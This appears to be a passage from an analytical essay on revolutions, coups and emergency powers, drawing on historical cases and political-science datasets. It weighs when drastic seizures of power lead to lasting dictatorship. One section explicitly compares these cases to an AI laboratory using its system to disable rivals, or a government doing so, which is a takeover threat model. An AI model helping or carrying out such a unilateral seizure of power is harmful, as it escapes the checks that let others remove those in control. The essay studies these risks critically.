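Portugal's Armed Forces Movement had promised in its first programme that voters would elect a constituent assembly within a year, and the election took place on the first anniversary of the coup. Some officers had wanted to postpone it, and some urged people to cast blank ballots. About 92% of registered voters took part. The moderate Socialists won 38% of the vote, and the Communists, whom the most powerful officers favoured, won about 12.5%. The radicals tried to carry on despite the result, a position similar to Trotsky's argument that an election could not keep up with a revolution. In Portugal, however, moderate officers,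 the Socialists, the Catholic Church and much of the rural north could cite the result against them. In November 1975 moderate units put down a rising by left-wing paratroopers, with few deaths. A new constitution came into force in April 1976.

The officers gave up power in stages. A military Council of the Revolution could block laws until parliament abolished it in 1982. This may have eased the transition, because officers who lost the argument still had some protection.

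The revolution turned out well for Portugal, but an assessment of it should also count the harm in Portugal's former colonies. The new government withdrew from them quickly. Civil wars in Angola and Mozambique then killed at least several hundred thousand people, and Indonesia invaded East Timor. The officers bear only part of the responsibility, because outside powers armed the combatants and the dictatorship's refusal to negotiate had left little time for an orderly handover.

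### Poland, 1989

Throughout the 1980s, Poland's economy was failing and most Poles did not want their communist government. Solidarity, an independent trade union, had gained about ten million members before the government declared martial law in December 1981 and banned it. Strikes returned in 1988. Neither side could defeat the other, and from February to April 1989 they held the Round Table negotiations, with Catholic clergy as observers.

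Their agreement was cautious. Solidarity could contest 35% of the seats in the lower house and all 100 in a new Senate. On 4 June, and in a run-off two weeks later, it won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 in the Senate. The Chinese army was also shooting protesters in Beijing on 4 June, so nobody could assume that communist rulers would accept defeat. Poland's rulers did accept it. They initially kept the presidency and the ministries that controlled the army and police, but a Solidarity adviser, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, became prime minister in August. Fully free parliamentary elections followed in 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that he would not send troops, which removed a threat Poland had faced since 1945.

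Nobody seized power in Poland, so one might object that it doesn't belong in this comparison. Collier and Mahoney (1996) observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* that disputes about case studies often come from disagreement over what to compare with what. Poland shows that people facing a severe and long-standing harm sometimes had a way to remove a regime without seizing power, and that it could produce a complete break with the past. The case is limited because the Polish government was willing to negotiate, and it cannot show how to carry out drastic unilateral action safely.

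### What differed

| Case | Who ruled after the break | National election | Who could remove the new rulers | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | One party | Held in 1917, result annulled | Nobody after January 1918 | Civil war, foreign troops |
| France | A committee of the Convention | Held in 1792, winners later purged | The Convention, which did so in 1794 | Invasion, civil war |
| Ethiopia | A military committee, then one man | None until 1987, under one-party rule | Nobody except armed rebels | Civil wars, Somali invasion |
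| Portugal | Officers alongside several parties | Held in 1975, result honoured | Rival officers, then parliament | Colonial wars, which it ended |
| Poland | Solidarity, with communists in key posts | Held in 1989, result honoured | Parliament | None |

Both of the good outcomes, Portugal and Poland, involved a broad coalition, but a broad coalition does not guarantee a good outcome. Nearly every part of Russian society welcomed the fall of the tsar, and a wide range of groups joined the strikes in Ethiopia, yet both revolutions ended badly. Iran is a clearer example, because liberals, communists, merchants and clergy overthrew the shah together in 1979, and within a few years the clergy had excluded or killed most of their partners. The revolutions in Portugal and Poland went well because the members of the coalition could still block one another after the old regime had gone.

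How soon elections follow a revolution matters less than one might expect, because the result still has to be enforced. Russians voted about eight months after the tsar fell, sooner than the Portuguese voted after their coup, but the Russian vote failed because the losers had soldiers and the winners did not. In Portugal the armed forces were divided, and in Poland the losers had been promised enough to make defeat bearable.

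War is the most serious rival explanation. All three countries that went on to mass killing were fighting at home, and the other two were not. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that violent conflict of this kind hardens revolutionary regimes. War can also make elections dangerous and coalitions hard to hold together, so it might have caused everything else in the table. But the new rulers had some choice about it. France declared the war that led to the invasion, Lenin invited a civil war, and Portugal's officers got out of the wars they had inherited.

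Portugal and Poland also had more educated populations than Russia in 1917 or Ethiopia in 1974, and Portugal had democratic neighbours that offered money and encouragement. The three failures are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be, because Lenin imitated the Jacobins and Mengistu imitated Lenin. Beck lists independence among the reasons researchers give for choosing particular cases.

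The best-supported condition for failure in these histories is that no one outside the ruling group could lawfully dismiss it. The evidence is moderate at most, because there are only five cases, chosen partly by outcome, and war at home could also explain the pattern. Timing is the main reason to think the missing check mattered apart from war. The Bolsheviks closed the Assembly before the worst of the civil war and banned factions after winning it, and the Terror in Paris reached its height when the French armies were advancing.

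## Statistical studies of revolutions and the regimes they left

To avoid relying on a few hand-picked cases, political scientists have compiled lists of hundreds of revolutions, uprisings and dictatorships and tallied their outcomes. But each group of researchers chooses its own definition of a revolution, and some of the results depend heavily on that choice.

### Why revolutionary dictatorships last

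Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, found that 20 of the 355 autocracies since 1900 came from a social revolution. They count a revolution as social only if a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrows the government, the old army and police collapse, and the new rulers start remaking property, class, religion or culture by force. Russia, China, Mexico, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran qualify. Russia is the only one of the five countries in the case histories that does. The French Revolution came too early, soldiers led the revolutions in Ethiopia and Portugal, and Poland's was peaceful.

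Levitsky and Way estimate that 71% of the revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years or more, compared with 19% of the other autocracies. In any given year, a revolutionary regime was about a fifth as likely to break down as another autocracy. Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and the others 15 years, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II*, which covers an earlier article by the same team.

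The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for income, economic growth, oil, and whether a party, an army, a monarch or one strongman was in charge. It narrowed when they compared revolutionary regimes only with other dictatorships that had a ruling party. Revolutionary regimes then had a little less than half the others' yearly risk of collapse, instead of a fifth. So having a ruling party probably explains some of the difference. Levitsky and Way reply that the parties were often weak or missing at the start. Cuba's Communist Party, for example, did not exist until six years after the revolution.

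Levitsky and Way found that revolutionary dictatorships last much longer than other dictatorships, which matters when judging whether a regime is worse. Their figures can't show that revolutions lead to dictatorship, because they drew all 20 regimes from a list of autocracies. A revolution that led straight to democracy could not have entered the sample. They also argue that remaking a society by force takes more coercion than a liberal democracy can permit.

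Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionaries usually take power in a weak position, because the old army and police have fallen apart and the new government has little to replace them with. Most new governments in that position look for allies, as Sukarno did in Indonesia after independence, but most revolutionary governments seize land and foreign companies, attack religious institutions or try to spread the revolution abroad. These actions threaten powerful people when the government is least able to defend itself. Levitsky and Way attribute this mainly to ideology, because leaders who feel certain of winning in the long run will take risks that a merely ambitious politician would avoid.

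These measures provoke armed resistance at home, often with foreign help, or a war with another country. Civil or external war followed 17 of the 20 revolutions, and some of the new regimes lost. Romanian troops ended the Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919 within about five months, and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia provoked a war with Vietnam that destroyed their regime.

The regimes that survive come out of the war much stronger. Their leaders stick together, because during a siege they regard defection as treason. Trotsky despised Stalin, but he pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it had excluded him. The army is loyal too, because the revolutionaries built it and put their comrades in command. Stalin purged 90% of the top military officials in 1937 and 1938 and faced no challenge from the army. The war also gives the government an excuse to destroy rival parties, landowners,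 churches and any other group an opposition could gather around. Dictatorships usually fall to a split among the leaders, a coup or mass protest, and a regime like this has protected itself against all three.

In the Democracy Paradox interview *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way attributed the strength of revolutionary regimes' institutions to their leaders' "reckless behavior in creating enemies".

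Bolivia's revolutionaries, by contrast, took power in 1952 and introduced radical reforms, but then dropped many of them to avoid a fight. They never built a powerful army or eliminated their rivals, and a coup removed them after twelve years. Levitsky and Way call it a paradox that moderation helps a revolutionary government survive its first years but leaves it vulnerable later. That vulnerability may be good for the people living under such a government.

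Twenty regimes is a small sample, and 17 of them were on the left. A reviewer of Levitsky and Way's book noted in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023) that only six regimes had all three of a united leadership, a strong and loyal army, and no surviving rivals. Five of these were clearly communist and the sixth, Angola, was arguably so. Levitsky and Way excluded 13 regimes that were under foreign control. Six of those were communist governments in Eastern Europe that had not come from a revolution of this kind, and the reviewer thought most of them had all three features anyway. If so, communist methods of organisation could account for part of what Levitsky and Way attribute to revolution and war. Algeria's government lasted six decades with only one of the three features.

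If wars destroy weak regimes, the regimes that remain will look strong whether or not the fighting strengthened them. This survivorship bias can't explain the 71% figure, because the 20 regimes include some that were overthrown, such as the Khmer Rouge and the first Taliban government. But it could explain some of the unity and loyalty that Levitsky and Way found in the survivors.

### What loose coalitions leave behind

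Mark Beissinger's list is much broader. It contains 345 episodes in which large numbers of people laid siege to their own government, aiming to replace the regime and bring about substantial political or social change. It includes both peaceful and violent episodes, as well as failed ones. Fewer than a quarter were attempts at social revolution. Beissinger can therefore compare different kinds of revolution, and successful revolutions with failed ones.

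In *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*, an interview with Laczó, Beissinger said that about three-quarters of revolutionary episodes in cities were armed before 1985 and that about three-quarters have been unarmed since. The most common form is now what he calls the urban civic revolution, in which organisers bring as many people as they can into a city's central squares.

Revolutionaries can disrupt a government most easily in its capital, but that is also where its troops can most easily reach them. In the nineteenth century they built barricades, but they usually lost as governments acquired better weapons. From the 1920s many moved to the countryside, where they were safer but could do less damage. Huge crowds offered another form of protection, since a government may hesitate to shoot hundreds of thousands of people in full view of the country. Crowds of that size became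 possible as the share of the world's people living in cities grew, from about 13% in 1900 to more than 54% today. Beissinger finds that urban civic revolutions succeed far more often than other kinds.

Organisers attract these numbers by asking very little of the people who join, who may agree only that the ruler has to go. Crowds in the Philippines brought down Ferdinand Marcos in four days in 1986, and Ukraine's Orange Revolution took about 17 days. Neither was long enough to settle a programme for government. Surveys from Ukraine, Egypt and Tunisia suggest that most participants had only a weak commitment to democratic values and cared more about corruption and the economy.

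The governments that follow are correspondingly weak. Their members quarrel, and they inherit the old bureaucracy with its corrupt relationships intact. Political freedom and accountability improve, but on average they remain below the level of an ordinary electoral democracy and decline over time. Corruption ends up almost the same as before the revolution, and almost the same as in countries where an uprising of this kind failed. Those countries give some idea of what would have happened without a victory.

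Social revolutions changed far more. Beissinger told Laczó that they were very good at creating order and made societies more equal, but also led to enormous losses of political freedom and more political killing. This is better evidence than the survival rates on whether such revolutions produce worse regimes, because Beissinger did not start with a list of dictatorships. It is still hard to interpret, because social revolutionaries wanted to transform the class structure, usually fought long wars and belonged to disciplined movements, and we can't tell from a comparison of averages which of these caused the repression and killing.

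### Revolutions with their own soldiers

A weak government may not last long enough to do much good. Clarke (2023), in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, looked for attempts to bring back the old rulers after the 123 successful revolutions since 1900 in Beissinger's data. Clarke counted coups, invasions, rebellions and uprisings that people who had held office under the old regime led or joined within ten years of the revolution. There were 98 such attempts against 65 of the new governments, so nearly half faced none. Twenty-two attempts succeeded, bringing down fewer than one in five of the new governments.

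Clarke measured violence by the number of deaths, by whether there had been at least two months of civil war, and by whether the new government had its own armed force. All three measures gave similar results. Counterrevolutions overthrew 5 of the 63 governments that had their own force and 17 of the 60 that did not. The old rulers tried to return about equally often after violent and peaceful revolutions, but they succeeded in about half of their attempts after peaceful revolutions and about a tenth after very violent ones. Clarke argues that peaceful crowds win when the army abandons the ruler, which leaves the army intact and able to abandon the new government too.

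Cuba had one revolution of each kind. In 1933, strikes, demonstrations and a revolt of junior officers drove out President Gerardo Machado. The left-leaning government that followed had no soldiers of its own and was soon fighting its former allies. After about a hundred days the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, forced it out. In 1959, Fidel Castro's guerrillas overthrew Batista. They had won their main victories with fewer than 1,000 fighters, but they became the core of an army that reached 300,000 by the early 1960s. Castro replaced three-quarters of the cabinet in the first year and dismantled what remained of Batista's army. When 1,400 American-backed exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the new army defeated them in under three days.

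Clarke treats resistance to counterrevolution mostly as an advantage, which is reasonable in a case like Egypt, where the military retook power two years after the 2011 uprising. But an army that prevents the old dictator from returning can also protect a new one, and Clarke concedes that violent revolutions often end in another dictatorship.

The data also raise a doubt about the first step in Levitsky and Way's explanation, that radical measures almost always provoke a counterrevolution. After Clarke adjusted for other differences, revolutions with left-wing demands were not clearly more likely than others to face an attempted restoration. This is an indirect test, because demands made during a revolution are not the same as measures taken afterwards, and Levitsky and Way count foreign wars as well as attempted restorations. Still, radical measures seem less certain to provoke a reaction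 than they suggest.

Clarke's statistical results rest on few cases. The estimate of which restorations succeeded uses 62 revolutions and adjusts for eleven other variables, which is many for so small a sample. The results held up, however, when Clarke changed the set of variables and removed the most influential cases. The death count includes people the old government killed, so it partly measures how brutal that government was.

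### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

The best-known source for Yudkowsky's claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011). Chenoweth and Stephan collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. They attribute the difference mainly to participation. More people will join a movement if they don't have to fight, and a large and varied movement is better at persuading soldiers and officials to change sides. They also report that successful nonviolent movements led to more durable democracies, with less risk of civil war.

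The claim about later democracy is the more important one here, because a movement can win and still leave a worse regime. In 2016, Markus Bayer, Felix Bethke and Daniel Lambach tested part of it by measuring how long new democracies survived between 1955 and 2010. Democracies survived substantially longer if a nonviolent campaign had taken place during the transition. This seems to conflict with Beissinger's finding that urban civic revolutions leave unstable governments, but Bayer and colleagues looked only at countries that had already become democracies, whereas many of Beissinger's governments never became democracies.

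Nonviolent campaigns were also better than violent ones at winning people over in a study by Orazani and Leidner, cited in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023). A later meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues likewise found that nonviolence attracts more support from onlookers. In much of this research, participants react to a description of a movement, so the results measure sympathy, which may have little to do with how an army behaves or what kind of government comes next. Meta-analyses can also exaggerate an effect if journals prefer to publish clear findings.

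Dworschak set out to check the original book and got the same coefficients for its eight main statistical models. But in three models, including the most complete one, the printed table marked the effect of nonviolence as highly significant when it was not significant by itself. According to a footnote, the marks referred to the joint effect of nonviolence and the number of participants. Testing the two together is defensible, because if nonviolence works by attracting people, a model that holds the number of people constant will hide part of its effect. Still, readers who skipped the footnote would have been far too confident that nonviolence had an effect of its own.

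Missing cases are a bigger problem. A failed armed rebellion usually leaves a trace in newspapers and history books, while a peaceful movement that collapses early may leave almost none. Fabrice Lehoucq looked for South American campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan had overlooked and found 13. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing but noted that Lehoucq might have applied different criteria. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. The fullest models had used only 134 of the 323 campaigns, which helps explain why they were so fragile.

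In April 2026, Crabtree and Holbein concluded in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that some results in Chenoweth and Stephan's book were misreported in its favour and that others changed under modest and reasonable adjustments. They found no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but stressed that they had not shown nonviolence to backfire. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables the same month. In August they responded with a working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects* as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". The size of the nonviolent advantage is therefore in dispute, though none of the critics has shown that violence works better.

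Part of the difficulty is deciding which campaigns were nonviolent. Beissinger points out that revolutions often combined peaceful and violent methods, as in South Africa and Ukraine, and that researchers have mostly ignored rioting. In *Codebook for Revolutions Dataset*, Ustyuzhanin, Korotayev and Semichev (2024) describe a newer list of 228 episodes from 2000 to 2024. They count an episode as unarmed if people mainly used civil resistance or improvised weapons, including Molotov cocktails. That is a sensible definition of unarmed, but treating all unarmed episodes as nonviolent will credit peaceful protest with some victories that rioters helped to win.

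### The recent decline

Since 2010, nonviolent campaigns have become more common but less successful. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reported Chenoweth's estimate that fewer than 34% had succeeded since then. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard puts the share of mass movements for democracy that have failed since 2010 at about 90%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the Lab's covers only movements that demanded democracy. Violent campaigns have also become less successful, and Chenoweth thinks nonviolent ones still succeed more often. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win* (2026) reported on a study led by Ilker Kalin in which nonviolent movements were more likely to succeed than violent ones and did so faster.

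One explanation, which Chenoweth suggested in an article summarised by Waging Nonviolence (2017), is that rulers have begun to take peaceful movements seriously as a threat and to respond more skilfully. Beissinger gave Laczó a more detailed account. Governments now push crowds away from important buildings and then repress them harder. Russia and China send friendly autocrats money, weapons and sometimes troops, and both have exported digital tools for controlling dissent. Crowds that gather online often have no leaders who can restrain them, and some have gone back to rioting. If this is right, success rates from the twentieth century are a poor guide to the present, because governments had not yet adapted.

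### Harsher starting conditions

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that people don't choose violence at random. They may turn to it because the government has closed off peaceful options, and a government like that tends to leave a country poorly prepared for democracy.

Cuba and Poland show why it is hard to isolate the effect of violence on the regime that follows a revolution. According to Clarke, the opposition to Batista in 1950s Cuba began as a coalition that used both peaceful and violent methods. When the moderates tried to negotiate, Batista refused, so the advocates of armed struggle won the argument. By the time he fled, Castro's guerrillas were the main fighting force left in the opposition. In Poland, the communist government agreed to talks in 1989. A dataset would record Cuba as a violent revolution followed by dictatorship and Poland as a peaceful one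 followed by democracy, but much of the difference in outcome could be due to Batista's refusal to negotiate rather than to the violence. His refusal made an armed revolution more likely and also discredited the moderates who might have shared power afterwards.

Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as income or the age of the old regime. A ruler's willingness to compromise is much harder to measure, and often nobody knows it until someone tests it. A movement's prospects also depend on who its members are. Manekin and Mitts found that nonviolent campaigns succeed less often when they represent excluded ethnic minorities, as Dollbaum and Borbáth explain in a replication report. Groups with worse chances of peaceful success have more reason to take up arms, so simply comparing the success rates of violent and nonviolent campaigns will make violence look less effective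 than it was for the people who chose it.

None of this shows that violence is harmless. Starting conditions may explain why people took up arms, but not everything they did after they won. Castro, for example, could have held elections after 1959, and the size and loyalty of his army help explain why nobody could make him.

Of the failure conditions, the destruction of rival institutions has the best support in these studies. There is moderate evidence that it makes a regime harder to remove. The gap in survival is large and remained after several adjustments, but the sample is small and mostly left-wing. There is also moderate evidence that violent revolutions leave regimes that are harder to overthrow, but only weak evidence that the violence itself causes later repression, since harsh starting conditions could produce both. The evidence that a narrow coalition is a separate failure condition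 is also weak. Broad coalitions left freer governments than disciplined revolutionary movements did, but those movements also had more radical aims and had usually fought a war.

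## Coups and emergency powers justified as rescue

A mass uprising needs thousands of people to join it, and some of them can withhold their help afterwards. An AI laboratory that disabled its rivals would need only its own system and the few people who control it, and a government could use agencies and soldiers it already commands. In this respect, both are more like insiders in a coup, or a leader who invokes emergency powers, than a mass uprising. Insiders can prepare in secret and finish within hours, and they depend little on partners who could block them later. They also tend to describe their actions as a rescue.

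The comparison with coups and emergency powers fits a government better than it fits an AI company, because a company has no legal authority over outsiders and no army, unless AI could take the army's place.

### Whether coups lead to democracy

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive by unconstitutional means. About half of all attempts fail. Political scientists long regarded successful coups as simply a threat to democracy, but several now argue that a coup against a dictator can lead to democracy, as in Portugal in 1974.

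The optimistic case rests mainly on what happened after the Cold War. Marinov and Goemans's *Coups and Democracy* (2013) found that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. An earlier version of the study, Goemans and Marinov's *Electoral Reversals* (2011), examined changes of leader in 164 countries between 1960 and 2004 and measured the time from each of 210 coups to the next election in which opposition parties could compete for the incumbent's office. Within five years, 25% of the 167 coups up to 1990 had been followed by such an election, compared with 74% of the 43 later ones. A later draft, summarised in The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012), put the second figure at two-thirds.

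These elections had some substance. In about three-quarters of cases, the coup leader was out of power afterwards. Among the post-Cold War elections for which Goemans and Marinov had international observers' verdicts, the observers found no serious fraud in 82%.

Goemans and Marinov explain the change with a simple model. Someone who has just seized power can try to keep it or call an election. Trying to keep power works with probability β and is worth 1 if it does. An election is worth *t*, the value to the coup leader of the policies the typical voter would choose. The leader calls the election if *t* is greater than β. After the Soviet Union collapsed, poor countries lost their main alternative to Western aid, and Western donors began to demand elections after a coup. A junta that refused might be unable to pay its troops, so β fell. In Niger, where aid paid for about 80% of the government's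 operating budget, the officer who took power in 1999 promptly assured the European Union that elections would follow.

The same pressure discourages some coups from happening. *A coup for democracy* (Goemans 2014) points out that plotters whose aims are less popular than the current ruler's would lose an election, so they have less reason to attempt a coup. Coups did become rarer after 1992. Dependence on aid was also associated with earlier elections only after the Cold War, as one would expect if donors' demands were responsible. On this account, soldiers gave up power largely because outsiders could withhold money if they kept it, and a junta that didn't need foreign money would have had less reason to leave.

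Holding elections is a fairly weak test of democracy, however. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2016) argued that researchers who relied on it had oversold the link between coups and democracy. Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) used a broader score of how democratic a regime is. Of 227 successful coups, 18% had led to a more democratic regime two years later and 40% to a less democratic one. In most of the rest, little had changed.

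Thyne and Powell (2016), in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy*, studied dictatorships from 1950 to 2008. They argue that new rulers have reasons to democratise quickly, since they need legitimacy and economic growth, and that even a failed coup shows a dictator the need to reform. They found that coups promoted democratisation, especially in the countries otherwise least likely to democratise. The effect may be small. When critics reran the analysis for the years after the Cold War, a recent coup raised the chance of democratisation by only about 1.2%, and the overall effect disappeared once they controlled for whether the army was already in charge. Military regimes have more coups than other dictatorships and are also more likely to democratise, so researchers who ignore this can attribute democratisation to coups when it would have happened anyway.

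In 2016 these critics, Wright, Geddes and colleagues, classified the outcomes of successful coups against dictatorships. Between 1950 and 1989, 14% of these coups led to democracy within two years, while 56% began a new dictatorship. From 1990 to 2015 the shares were 40% and 50%, so democracy had become much more likely, but a new dictatorship was still the most common outcome. In both periods, the remaining coups changed the leader but not the regime.

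Those percentages don't measure how much difference the coup made, because some of the dictatorships might have fallen without one. To estimate the coup's effect, Wright and colleagues compared the years soon after a coup with other years under the same dictatorship, using 285 dictatorships. Coups made a new dictatorship more likely in both periods, but had no statistically clear effect on the chance of democracy.

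Michael Miller, another political scientist, objected to the comparison. A junta that leaves within two years has no later years of rule to compare with its first ones, so it drops out of the estimate. The estimate therefore excludes the juntas most likely to include soldiers who kept their word. Miller instead compared years within the same country and found that coups since the Cold War were associated with democratisation.

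Wright and colleagues replied that they had reported the same result in an appendix, and they listed the sixteen short-lived regimes that their main method had left out. Eight of these gave way to democracy, but four of the eight had come to power by removing an elected government, so their departure only restored what soldiers had taken away. The dispute about democratisation therefore depends largely on the other four: Haiti after 1988, Guinea-Bissau after 2003, Niger after 2010 and Egypt after 2011. None of these is an encouraging example, because soldiers later overthrew an elected government in Haiti in 1991, in Guinea-Bissau in 2012, in Egypt in 2013 and in Niger in 2023.

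The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Marinov and Goemans counted elections and included coups against democracies, which tend to recover quickly, whereas Wright and colleagues counted democracies, and only where a dictator had ruled before. Both sides could accept that since 1990 a successful coup against a dictator has led to democracy somewhat less than half the time, and that nobody can say with much confidence how often democracy would have come without the coup.

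The coups that went badly often made life worse than it had been under the old dictator. Wright and colleagues found that when a coup produced a new dictatorship, repression was higher the year after than the year before. In Guinea, Captain Dadis Camara took power in December 2008, a day after the longtime dictator died, and some citizens welcomed him as a relief. In September 2009, security forces killed more than 150 people at a protest against his government. Repression fell after coups that led to democracy, but only since the end of the Cold War. The evidence on killings is thin because it includes just seven coups of each kind.

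*Research Interests*, Miller's online guide to his work, describes a later book on 139 transitions to democracy since 1800. More than nine in ten came either after a violent shock, such as a coup, a civil war or defeat abroad, or when an established ruling party was confident of winning elections. But the figure covers only transitions to democracy, so it can't show how often coups lead to democracy.

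The plotters' rank seems to matter too. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compared coups by senior officers with coups by the middle and lower ranks. Senior officers succeeded much more often, but their coups mostly rearranged the existing elite and rarely led to democracy. Successful coups from below were more likely to bring down the regime and create an opening for democracy, as the one by Portugal's captains and majors did. The directors of a laboratory or the heads of a government would be acting from the top, like the senior officers.

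### Promises to give power back

Since the Cold War, people who overthrow elected governments have usually said that they are saving democracy. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) calls a coup promissory when the soldiers present it as a defence of democratic legality and promise elections as soon as possible. Open-ended coups, which come with no such promise, have become less common. Bermeo's *Supplemental Material* (2016) lists 13 coups against democracies between 1991 and 2014, of which 11 were promissory.

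The outcomes varied widely. Neighbouring states reversed the coup in Lesotho within weeks. Haiti's junta stayed for three years, until an American-led force arrived to remove it. Coup leaders Yahya Jammeh in the Gambia, Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara in Niger and Frank Bainimarama in Fiji held elections and won them. Baré Maïnassara dissolved the electoral commission while the vote was under way. Bainimarama took nearly eight years to hold his election, and Jammeh ruled for 22 years. In Pakistan, Pervez Musharraf allowed parliamentary elections after three years but remained president until 2008.

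In the other five countries (Thailand, Honduras, Madagascar, Mali and Guinea-Bissau), someone other than the coup's leader took office after an election held within five years. By that fairly generous test, the soldiers kept their promise in five of the eleven cases. The test counts Thailand, even though its army returned power in 2007 and took it again in 2014. It also doesn't measure whether a country was better off than it would have been without the coup.

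The elections in the Gambia, Niger and Fiji show why a promise of elections is a weak safeguard. The coup leaders decided when to hold the vote, who would run it and whether they could stand, so they were able to keep their promise and stay in power.

Outside pressure has also weakened. Soldiers who took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023 all promised a limited transition, then turned from Western partners towards Russia. By July 2025 each government had given its leader about five more years without an election. If Marinov and Goemans are right about aid, this is roughly what to expect once a junta can find another patron.

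### The Roman dictatorship

A coup leader breaks the rules and then decides alone how long to stay in power. Some constitutions are designed to allow equally fast action within the law, by letting one person rule for a while on conditions set beforehand. The early Roman Republic had the best-known arrangement of this kind.

Rome normally had two consuls, elected for a year, and either could block the other. In a crisis, usually at the Senate's request, one of the consuls named a dictator, by custom someone other than himself, whom no colleague could block. The dictator had a specific task, such as fighting a war, ending a disturbance or holding elections while the consuls were away. He left office when he had finished it, or after six months at the latest. The other magistrates kept their posts under him, and the Senate kept control of the treasury.

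The Romans appointed dictators dozens of times between about 500 and 202 BC, and according to their historians, none of these dictators made himself a permanent ruler. The most famous was Cincinnatus, who supposedly left his farm, defeated an enemy army and went home after about two weeks. Livy wrote that version more than four centuries later, and it is partly legend. But the record for the third century BC is more reliable, and the office seems to have worked much as the rules required then.

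Nobody then held the dictatorship for 120 years, until Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC and occupied Rome with his army. Both consuls were dead. At Sulla's suggestion, a caretaker official proposed a law making him dictator so that he could write laws and restore order to the state. The law set no time limit, and the task had no clear end. Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. At least several hundred people died, and perhaps several thousand.

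Sulla resigned within about three years and retired to the country, so leaders do sometimes give up power of this sort. But he left when he chose, after killing his opponents and rewriting the constitution, and other ambitious generals had seen how he had taken power.

Julius Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days, and he used it to hold elections. He later received the office for a year, then for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. A group of senators murdered him within weeks. The civil wars that followed ended with Augustus as sole ruler.

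The written rules only partly explain the early dictators' good behaviour. Their soldiers were mostly citizens with farms to go back to, and a dictator who refused to leave would have struggled to find anyone to obey him. By Sulla's time many soldiers depended on their general for land and money, and the six-month limit failed once a commander had an army that was more loyal to him than to the Republic.

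### Article 48 in Germany

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 gave emergency powers to the holder of a permanent office, the elected president. Under Article 48, a president who judged that public order was in serious danger could use the army, take whatever measures were necessary and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and personal liberty. He had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, immediately and cancel the measures if it demanded this. The article also called for a law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

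Parliament had the right to end any emergency, but Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve parliament. He also appointed the chancellor, who had to sign his decrees.

The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 on 136 occasions by the usual count, against uprisings from the left and right and during the hyperinflation of 1923. Critics thought he used it too readily, especially for economic policy. But parliament resumed legislating after each crisis, and the republic was more stable when he died in 1925 than when he took office.

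His successor, Paul von Hindenburg, was a retired field marshal with little attachment to the republic. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the budget of his chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, who then enacted it by emergency decree. The Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, as the constitution allowed. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, and the government issued a new version of the decree while there was no parliament to cancel it. In the election that followed, the Nazi party rose from 12 seats to 107.

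After that, decrees gradually replaced laws. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to 66. In July 1932 another chancellor, Franz von Papen, used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, which covered more than half the country. By the time Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933, Germans were used to being governed by presidential decree.

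On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the Reichstag building, Hitler's cabinet obtained a decree under Article 48 that suspended basic rights throughout Germany. The decree had no end date and stayed in force until 1945. In March an Enabling Act let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The act was limited to four years, but a one-party Reichstag renewed it twice, and in 1943 Hitler extended it by his own decree.

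Article 48 was one cause of the collapse, though perhaps not the main one. The Depression had put millions out of work, and after July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held most of the seats in the Reichstag, so no democratic government could have had a majority. Without emergency powers there might have been paralysis or an open coup. But the article let Hindenburg and his advisers keep governing without a majority, which gave them less reason to look for one while it was still possible. Ebert had used the same article with a better result, partly because he wanted parliament to recover.

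### States of emergency since 1974

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while a state of emergency was in force. The increase is relative, so a hypothetical yearly risk of 4% would rise to 7%. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage, but a 75% increase is large for something that nearly every constitution permits.

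As with armed revolutions, a crisis may explain both the drastic step and the decline that follows. Some leaders also intend to entrench themselves and use an emergency to do it, but might have found another way without one. The 75% figure is therefore better read as a warning sign than as a measure of the damage a declaration causes.

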